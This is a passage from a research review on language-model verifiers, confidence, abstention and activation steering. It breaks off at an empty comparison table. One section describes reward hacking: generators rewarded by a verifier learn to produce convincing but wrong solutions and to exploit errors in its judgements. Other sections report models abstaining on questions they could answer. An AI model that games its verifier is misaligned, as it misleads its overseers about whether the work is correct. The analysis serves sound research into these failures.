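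The Meituan team also tied the influence of verification to the quality of the attempts, to discourage shortcuts, which might include writing solutions so bad that they are easy to judge. The team reports that the extra phase made training converge faster and improved generation, but it gives no figures for these effects, so the claim adds little to the evidence from the small models.

### Teaching a verifier to find the fault

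A verifier trained on right-or-wrong labels can learn to reject a bad solution, but the labels don't identify where the solution went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan address this by showing a model the reference solution. A model that can't find an error on its own can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution.

In self-trained verification, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The student writes a verdict and a critique without access to the reference, which only the teacher is given. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, and also rewards the student for a correct verdict. The trained student needs no reference at answering time.

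In tests of the method, Qwen3-8B served as both generator and verifier. The verifier criticised each solution and the generator revised it, until the verifier accepted it or 20 rounds had passed. On mathematics problems that the generator had solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems that it had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy with the trained verifier was 5.5%, about twice the untrained result. On similarly difficult science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

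These results also beat single answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, but a single answer is an easy baseline for a system that can make 20 revisions.

In one experiment on the effect of critiques, every version of the system received correct verdicts, so only the wording of the feedback differed. Critiques from the untrained verifier raised accuracy on the easier set by 5.2 points compared with a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and critiques from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

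Rewarding the verifier for its verdicts alone helped only slightly, and adding a meta-verifier had little effect. The meta-verifier result isn't a fair test of DeepSeek's method, because the experiment used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's own meta-verifier.

The researchers then trained the generator inside the revision loop. They started with a version that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards could no longer improve, kept the verifier fixed, and rewarded the generator if its final revision matched the reference answer. The table averages accuracy over the two sets of mathematics problems.

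| Training of the generator | First attempt, no verifier | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, checking itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The first attempts improved even though the reward depended only on the last attempt. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps brought no gain. A generator that checked itself in the loop gained 6.1 of the 7.5 points, so most of the improvement in first attempts came from training in the loop rather than from the trained verifier. The trained verifier made more difference after repeated revision.

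Training with right-or-wrong rewards may also make a model worse at using criticism. With the original Qwen3-8B, revising a solution worked better than sampling new ones for the same amount of computation. After right-or-wrong training, sampling worked better, and after training in the loop, revision did again. Wu and Raghunathan attribute the result after right-or-wrong training to the model never having learned to use feedback. But the original model hadn't learned to either, and revision still worked better for it, so right-or-wrong training may have weakened an ability it already had.

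### Selecting answers with an untrained verifier

The prover-verifier deliberation that Sedoc and colleagues tested involves no training. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier on GPQA Diamond. The table compares the results with those from sampling Sonnet eight times and counting an answer as high-confidence only if all eight samples matched.

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy on covered questions | Model calls per question |
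|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | 77% | 84.2% | About 3 |
| Deliberation with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | About 6 |
| Agreement among eight samples | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |

Forcing the verifier to challenge every answer at least once raised accuracy but lowered coverage. Agreement among samples did better than this stricter version on both measures, but used two more calls. Sedoc and colleagues argue that an answer's surviving a challenge is a better sign of correctness than its stability. Their comparison with eight samples doesn't support that, though deliberation uses fewer calls.

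The two methods make partly different errors. All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the stricter deliberation did not approve the answer on eight of these. It also did not approve the answer on 27 questions where the samples agreed on the right one. Accuracy was 96.3% when both methods approved the answer, but they did so on only 54% of the questions.

The verifier also has to know enough about the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, 15.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted from Sonnet were right, 7.1 percentage points less than among the rest. In a stronger pairing, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59.0% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. If so, a system that relied on Haiku's verdicts would be most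 confident in the answers Haiku was least able to assess.

### When a generator learns to satisfy the verifier

Even a fairly accurate verifier can be unreliable on hard problems. Suppose a generator is right in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the verifier accepts 98% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts about 10 right solutions and 50 wrong ones, so only about one accepted solution in six is right. If acceptance earns a reward, most of the reward goes to wrong solutions, and training moves the generator towards whatever features led the verifier to accept them.

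Something similar can happen without any training, when a generator rewrites its solutions until a verifier accepts them and they become more convincing but not more correct. In the revision loop, the untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. Wu and Raghunathan found that solutions accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be right as those accepted by the untrained one at the same coverage, and that the share of accepted solutions that were right rose as the rounds continued.

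Repeating the check helps only if the verifier sometimes detects the fault, because a fault it never detects will pass all 64 checks. DeepSeek's generator may be especially prone to such faults because it started from the verifier's weights and could have inherited the same blind spots. Experts, whose grades are an independent check, judged that the model had fully solved 20 of the 24 contest problems. They also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement between experts and the labels that replaced human grading during training, but they don't give a rate.

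It is safer to use the verifier to guide the generator but not to reward it. When Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator in the loop, they based the reward on the reference answer, so a wrong solution received no reward even if the verifier accepted it. The generator could still have been rewarded for bad reasoning that reached the right answer.

That protection requires an answer key, and many tasks don't have one. For a proof, the alternative is to write it in a formal language such as Lean, whose software accepts only valid steps. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. An essay or a medical opinion has neither an answer key nor a formal checker, so the verifier has to learn from the judgements of people or another model. A generator rewarded by that verifier can learn to exploit the mistakes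 in those judgements.

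## Interventions inside the model

When a verifier criticises an answer, anyone can read the criticism and compare the answers before and after it. The influence of a model's own confidence is harder to observe. If a model abstains more often when its confidence is low, the low confidence may cause the abstention, or an obscure topic may cause both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes.

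Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried this with multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions. Their experiment, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, has four phases:

1. The model chooses one of four options and can't abstain. The team takes the probability of the chosen option, adjusted by temperature scaling, as its confidence. In a separate prompt, the model rates its own answer in words.
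2. The model sees the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. The team alters the model's internal state as it responds.
4. The prompt states a confidence threshold and tells the model to abstain if its confidence is lower.

The team measured confidence in the first phase because a probability recorded while abstention is possible may already reflect the decision to abstain.

### Abstention follows confidence loosely

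GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the 1,000 questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its first-phase confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty was. On a measure of fit where 0 is a useless predictor and 1 is a perfect one, confidence scored 0.106 and difficulty scored 0.019.

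The difficulty score was the share of 20 other attempts, with the options reordered, that GPT-4o got right. GPT-4o's abstention was therefore more closely related to how strongly it favoured an option at the time than to how often it got the question right. But 0.106 is a weak fit, so most of the variation in abstention had other sources.

GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was about five points higher than the accuracy of near 63.7% expected from declining at random. Kumaran and colleagues don't report the accuracy that a simple threshold on first-phase confidence would have achieved at the same coverage, but it can be estimated from the AUROC. The article gives an AUROC of 0.90, apparently for a separate set of calibration questions. The supplement gives 0.746 for the questions in the experiment itself and doesn't explain the difference.

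The table uses the supplement's figures. The last column is an estimate that assumes the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Model | Accuracy, no abstention | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | AUROC of confidence | Estimated accuracy with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69% | 0.75 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57% | 0.63 | 60% |
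| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71% | 0.70 | 78% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 77% | 0.68 | 86% |

The accuracy figures for answered questions come from the counts of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the supplement lists slightly higher figures that don't match its own counts.

By this estimate, a confidence threshold would have beaten all four models' own choices. The estimate uses bell curves for convenience, but a threshold on GPT-4o's confidence would have given at least 77% accuracy even if we assume only that higher confidence always goes with a higher chance of being right. If its AUROC really were 0.90, the estimate would be about 94%. Gemma had less to gain from a threshold because its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

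The prompt may have contributed to the poor choices. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the line "It's better to be safe than sorry". Some abstentions may therefore have meant "none of these is right" rather than "I don't know".

A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the team left it out of the analysis. The results therefore come from models that abstained more often under this prompt, and they may not hold for models that nearly always answer.

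### Steering a model towards answering

The third phase used activation steering. Researchers average a model's activations at one layer and token over two contrasting sets of examples, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model processes new questions:

steered activations = original activations + α × (high-confidence average − low-confidence average)

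A negative α steers the model towards low confidence. The method requires access to the activations, so the team used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They calculated the averages from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. They applied the difference between the averages at the last token before the response. The strongest steering added a vector only about 6% of the activations' usual size.

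Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The model's internal state at these layers therefore affects whether it answers.

Accuracy changed much less than the share of questions answered. Gemma's answers were right 59.2% of the time when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% of the time when it answered nearly all of them. Steering adds the same numbers on every question, so it can make a model answer more or less often overall, but it supplies no new information about which answers are right.

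### More confidence or a lower threshold?

Adding ten points to a model's confidence on every question has the same effect on abstention as lowering its threshold for answering by ten points. To tell these two changes apart, Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among its possible causal routes. They attributed 67% of their intervention's effect on abstention to shifted confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

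These percentages sum to 132% when the remaining direct effect (39% of the total) is included. They aren't shares of a whole, because effects in this kind of regression don't add up exactly.

The bigger problem is the definition of shifted confidence, which is the change in

probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than the best answer. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstention 0.25, a difference of 0.12. If steering lowers that difference by 0.15 on a typical question, Gemma abstains. The analysis therefore shows that steering changed Gemma's choices by changing its output probabilities, but this was almost inevitable because those probabilities determined its choices.

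The steering direction has the same weakness, because the team used that difference to choose the high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The direction therefore points from questions where Gemma nearly abstained to questions where it was far from abstaining. It could represent confidence in an answer, a general readiness to answer, or a mix of both.

Kumaran and colleagues built their steering vector in the same setting where they applied it because researchers usually do so. But the probabilities recorded in their fourth phase already reflected the threshold in the prompt, so the vector may have contained a decision about abstaining. Building it from first-phase questions would have tested the claim better, because the vector couldn't then have contained such a decision.

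Gemma's activations from the first phase also predicted which questions it would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the team accounted for its token probabilities and verbal ratings. The activations therefore contain information that neither measure of confidence captures, and the team doesn't know what it is.

### What happens when the prompt states the threshold

In the fourth phase, the team prompted the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, to answer if the estimate was above the stated threshold, and otherwise to choose a fifth option that referred the question to an "oracle". They used 11 thresholds, from 0 to 100%.

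GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence still helped predict which questions it declined. The threshold alone had a fit of 0.105, and adding confidence raised this to 0.241. Its abstentions depended on both quantities, as the instruction required, but with the wrong weights. A one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold, when it should have offset a one-point rise. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but according to the fitted equation, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%.

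The stricter instructions also bought little accuracy. Each ten-point rise in the threshold made GPT-4o's answers only about one percentage point more accurate.

As the threshold rose, the models gradually became more likely to abstain. A model that followed the instruction exactly would instead switch from always answering to always abstaining once the threshold passed its confidence. According to the fitted equations, raising the threshold from 0 to 100% could at most increase the chance of abstaining on a given question from 17% to 83% for GPT-4o, from 22% to 78% for DeepSeek, and from 5% to 95% for Gemma.

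Gemma's sharper response is partly due to the choice of prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. At that threshold, 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80%, so the effect doesn't depend on one wording. The other seven didn't exceed 80%, although all 20 stated the same rule. The experiment shows that Gemma can respond to a stated threshold, but not how often it would for a user who hadn't searched for the right wording.

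### Verbal confidence as a second signal

The verbal ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the token probabilities. Even so, the ratings helped predict abstention in every model. For GPT-4o in the second phase, adding them to token-probability confidence and the other predictors raised the fit from 0.153 to 0.215.

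Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention depends both on how strongly the model favours an answer and on a separate self-evaluation. The evidence for the role of self-evaluation is correlational, because they didn't intervene on the model's ratings of its answers. A model that is wary of certain topics might rate its answers lower and also abstain more, whether or not those answers are wrong. The team controlled for question content, but their summary of it kept only 23% of the variation. Whichever explanation is right, a model that abstains partly based on a signal so weakly related to accuracy will tend to withhold wrong answers less reliably than a threshold on its token probabilities would.

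In another experiment from the same group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examined where the ratings come from. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each question and answer followed by a request for a confidence rating. Gemma might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might form an estimate as it processes the answer and retrieve it later.

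The line break immediately after the answer can distinguish these possibilities, because its activations can't reflect a request that comes later. The team ran several experiments there:

- Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.
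- Copying the line break's activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the second rating, though its question and answer stayed the same. Copying them from another question with a high rating didn't.
- With a shorter prompt, the team stopped the last token before the rating from drawing on the line break, and about 21% of the ratings changed. Stopping it from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control.

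These results support the idea that Gemma stores an estimate and retrieves it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues think this is the main way Gemma produces the rating, but the difference between 21% and 10% is modest, so other mechanisms may also contribute.

The stored estimate contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. But the ratings were no better than the average token probability at identifying right answers (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related problem, the inflated confidence that models state.

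Steering at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating. For open questions, the model therefore seems to form its estimate after it has produced the answer. That is too late for the model to use the estimate in deciding whether to answer, though it could still use it to correct itself. Multiple choice is different because the model reads all the options before it responds, and there, activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's verbal ratings.

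### Information that the answer doesn't use

Researchers have often found signs of error inside models. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, reported that the internal states of LLaMA models differed depending on whether the models were processing genuine or fabricated answers. A common interpretation of such findings, reflected in the title of *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), is that a model can hold information about its errors that its answers don't reveal.

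A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read both the correctness of an answer and Gemma's later rating from several positions where steering had no effect on the rating. Gemma apparently didn't use the information at those positions to produce its rating.

A model's activations don't always contain better information about correctness than its outputs do. In the multiple-choice experiment, a probe at the last token before Gemma's answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from Gemma's token probabilities. Any information the probe detected beyond the two confidence measures didn't predict abstention. So Gemma's poor choices about when to abstain didn't come from failing to use much better information, at least none that a linear probe could find.

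### Known and unknown names

Some decisions to answer depend on whether the model recognises the name in the question, which is a simpler signal than confidence. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. People can often say what a direction represents.

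Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, they found one direction that was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown names, across all four categories. For example, the known-name direction responded to the film *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-name direction to the made-up title "20 Angry Men".

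They then intervened in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a made-up player.

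The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, but the interventions worked on the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training taught the model to use an existing name-recognition signal to determine when to decline to answer.

The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary behaviour, for two reasons. The team discarded names about which the model knew only one fact, so the experiment didn't test cases of doubt. The team also added about twice the activations' usual size to them, whereas Kumaran, Daw and colleagues added at most 6% in the experiment on abstention. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

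*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built a more interpretable approximation of the model, traced how its features (components that often correspond to recognisable concepts) influenced each other, and tested their explanation by changing features in the original model.

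In this account, Haiku declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for known names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responds with an apology and a statement that it has no record of him. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, and weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

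The account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successful cases.

They used the mechanism to explain a mistake that Haiku made without any intervention. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name, and these features suppressed the "can't answer" features even though Haiku didn't know the answer. When they strongly inhibited the known-answer features, Haiku declined to answer. Without intervention,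 it also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

This may help explain why models invent references, which Kalai and colleagues' singleton rate doesn't readily predict. Recognising an author is usually a fair sign that the model knows something about them, but it doesn't mean the model can recall the title of a paper they wrote.

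## Behavioural tests of whether models act on confidence and stated stakes

Behavioural tests need only a prompt, not the access to activations that steering requires, so researchers can also run them on commercial models. They state a penalty for wrong answers, raise it, and count how often the model declines to answer.

A high number of abstentions by itself is weak evidence that a model is following a stated threshold. According to Moon, the model must be free to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that mentions abstaining meets only the first condition, yet it can raise abstention sharply.

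### One line outweighs the threshold

Moon separated these effects using 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. The prompt stated the threshold t in Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric wording, with a reward of t for abstaining. A second version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon mainly tested 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three from each of the four open models used in the temperature test. The table shows the percentage of questions on which models abstained.

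| Model | No line, no threshold | No line, t = 0.5 | No line, t = 0.75 | No line, t = 0.9 | Line, no threshold | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.75 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
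| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 0.75, the line raised average abstention in the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Tightening the threshold from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line in place and by 5.5 points without it. A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't abstain much more, but Phi-4's abstention rate could have risen much further and also barely changed.

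Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold value did. At t = 0.75 without the line, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that allowed "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold gave 55%.

Averages can hide inconsistent decisions, so Moon also checked each question separately. If a model's confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold, it must decline at 0.75 any question it declines at 0.5. Without the line, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and the worst, the released OLMo 3, broke it on 40%. However, a stricter threshold might itself change the model's confidence, and a small change to the prompt might change a close decision.

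With the line, reversals fell to 2%, mostly because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold. Declining that often would follow the rule if the models gave almost all their answers less than a 50% chance of being right, but such confidence would be far too low. At t = 0.5, P(True), corrected with labelled answers, picked out 46% of the questions as worth answering, and the models were right on 71% of those.

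Moon worked alone and mainly on small models, and some of the results depend on how the replies were graded. Without the line, models often abstained indirectly, so a language model had to judge which replies counted as abstentions. It agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample. A simpler grader that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" agreed on 84% and missed nearly all the abstentions of three of the four model families. The response to the threshold was flat with both graders, but a weaker finding changed direction. With the language model grading, the checkpoints answered 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, but with the simpler grader they answered 3 points less often.

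### Giving the model the probability

To test whether models struggle with the comparison between confidence and threshold, Moon included both numbers in the prompt. The model saw its earlier answer to one of 50 questions, a stated probability that this answer was right, and the threshold, and was asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. At 20% it should abstain under both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer under both.

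The score is how much more readily the model gives the answer at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9 in cases of the first kind, minus the same difference in cases of the second kind. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

The measure penalises models that respond gradually. A model with every cut-off in the right place would score only about 0.22 if its choices shifted as gradually as OLMo 3's. The fitted cut-offs, the supplied probabilities at which a model answers half the time, are easier to interpret. When the prompt stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the released OLMo 3's cut-offs were 55%, 64% and 68%, a rise of 13 points instead of the required 40. Tulu 3's cut-off fell from 11% to 5% when it should have risen. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's choices also depended about as much on their own P(True) as on the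 supplied probability, so the models weren't simply comparing that probability with the threshold.

The checkpoints did better when the prompt referred to an unspecified quiz question instead of including a real one. The average score rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3's preference-trained checkpoint reached 0.51. Including a real question and answer seems to interfere with a comparison that some models can partly make in the abstract.

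*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. As Moon summarises it, the leading models in that study refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but they did not always make the choices that would have earned the most. They chose better when they were given the decision on its own, or when prompts split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. When the task is split, the model has its confidence estimate before it decides and can use it in the decision.

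A model may be good at the comparison but still not use it when deciding whether to abstain. In a smaller test with 20 questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on Moon's measure and Phi-4 scored 0.31, yet these are the two models in the table whose abstention hardly changed.

### Larger models and larger penalties

In the two-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the four commercial models, including GPT-5, abstained more as the threshold t rose, with one exception. They still abstained far too little to avoid negative scores. They scored between −0.05 and −0.31 per question at t = 0.75, and between −1.01 and −1.50 at t = 0.9.

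These scores also put an upper limit on how accurate the models' answers were. At t = 0.9, a model needs to be right on 90% of the questions it answers to break even. If each model got as many questions right as it did when prompted always to guess, the scores imply that only 71% to 74% of its answers were right. If it got fewer right, the percentage would be lower.

Moon ran the same procedure on the four small released models, using 200 similar questions. None abstained detectably more often at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75. At t = 0.75, OLMo 3 declined 88% of the questions and answered the other 24 incorrectly, which gave it a score of −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31.

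*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that scale alone doesn't make a model respond to stakes. Its test, RiskEval, covers ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty, varied up to 100 points, for a wrong answer. It also asked for the model's confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K.

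Abstention and stated confidence both stayed nearly flat across the whole range. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. The next table shows scores for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by the penalty plus 1, so each is roughly the negative of the fraction of all questions that the model answered wrongly.

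| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score, model's own decisions | Score, threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The results on this exam are too poor to support Wang and colleagues' reading of the improvement, which is that models have information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. An ECE of about 0.5 means that stated confidence was far too high. Even with the outside threshold, all ten models scored below 0, so they would have done better by never answering, which scores 0 and requires no confidence estimate.

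The case is stronger on GPQA Diamond, where most of the models were much better calibrated. Averaged over all penalties, the outside threshold raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32 and also raised the other nine models' scores.

RiskEval also measures how often a model's decision matches its stated confidence. A model that always answers and always states 100% confidence would match perfectly, so the measure can favour overconfidence. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 62% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning only 12%, though DeepSeek was better calibrated.

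The prompt may explain some of the failure to abstain. Both versions of RiskEval's prompt ask the model to "provide your best answer", and GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess. The two instructions aren't equivalent, because RiskEval's prompt mentions abstention, but its wording still encourages answering. RiskEval also requires the model to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas the prompt from Kalai and colleagues states it.

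### Prompts that make models abstain

Zong and colleagues designed a prompt, I-CALM, to make models better at choosing when to abstain. It asks the model for its confidence, states the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and adds five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. They score it by the share of likely errors the model withholds plus the share of right answers it keeps, minus 1. Across three models on PopQA, I-CALM scored an average of 28.7% higher than the strongest baseline with the same coverage.

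GPT-5 mini was the exception. The last column of this table is calculated from the reported figures, using I-CALM's payoffs.

| Method, GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Errors withheld | Right answers kept | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 47% | 5% | 99% | −0.05 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 78% | 88% | 47% | 0.45 |
| Threshold on verbal confidence | 56% | 68% | 66% | 82% | 0.37 |
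| I-CALM | 56% | 65% | 64% | 81% | 0.34 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |

I-CALM removed many errors, but GPT-5 mini would have scored higher under the announced payoffs by never answering. It was right on 65% of the questions it answered, below the 70% needed for answering to score as well as abstaining. The model scored highest when it was simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, with no mention of payoffs.

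The plain instruction is hard to rely on, though. When given it, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, and Llama-3-8B answered almost none.

When Zong and colleagues varied the parts of I-CALM, the announced reward for abstaining had the most influence. Asking for confidence kept models from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles directed abstention towards likely errors. The reward's influence seems at odds with the results for the small checkpoints, which hardly reacted when the reward rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon suggests that models may respond much less to the size of the reward than to whether there is one.

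Models can also make the opposite mistake, abstaining because of the prompt when their uncertainty doesn't justify it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

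The models chose the third option almost as often when it was labelled "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", and one model's response explained that "Cerulean" stood for uncertainty. The choice was not random either, since in repeat runs the models picked "Unknown" all three times on 66% of the affected problems.

Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right. This doesn't prove that they could answer all along, as Ling and colleagues claim, because guessing gives 50%. A model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also get 66%, and "Unknown" would be a fair description of the other two-thirds. Since 66% is below the threshold of 0.75, abstaining on the whole group would have been the right policy.

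The result could also mean that the models gave "Unknown" as an answer, not as an abstention. In both sets of logic problems, "Unknown" is a standard label for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute, so a model that fails to find a proof may wrongly conclude that none exists. The models chose "Unknown" more often on problems with longer proofs. When Ling and colleagues asked them why they had chosen it, the reason they gave was nearly always that the problem had no answer, and hardly ever that they couldn't solve it. This reading would also explain why multiple-choice questions, which always have an answer among the options, were barely affected.

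Training also affects how often models choose "Unknown". The instruction-tuned versions of the two smallest Gemma 4 models chose it more often than the base versions did, but this difference mostly disappeared in the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models.

### Confidence can matter while the threshold doesn't

Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma abstain far more often by steering it towards low confidence. This is compatible with the finding that models ignore a penalty of 100 points, if we suppose that a model declines when its confidence falls below an internal cut-off. Lowering its confidence would then make it decline more, wherever the cut-off is. The steering experiment did not require the cut-off to match a number in the prompt. In the part of the study that did state a threshold, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, by Moon's account, when the threshold was only 10%.

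The small checkpoints also chose reasonable questions to answer, but at t = 0.5 they answered far too few. When the prompt included the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% of the questions and were right on more than 80% of those, compared with 47% when they had to answer every question. Picking the same number of questions by P(True) gave no clear improvement.

The studies differ in several ways at once:

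| Study | Models | How the prompt offered abstention | How it stated the stakes | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
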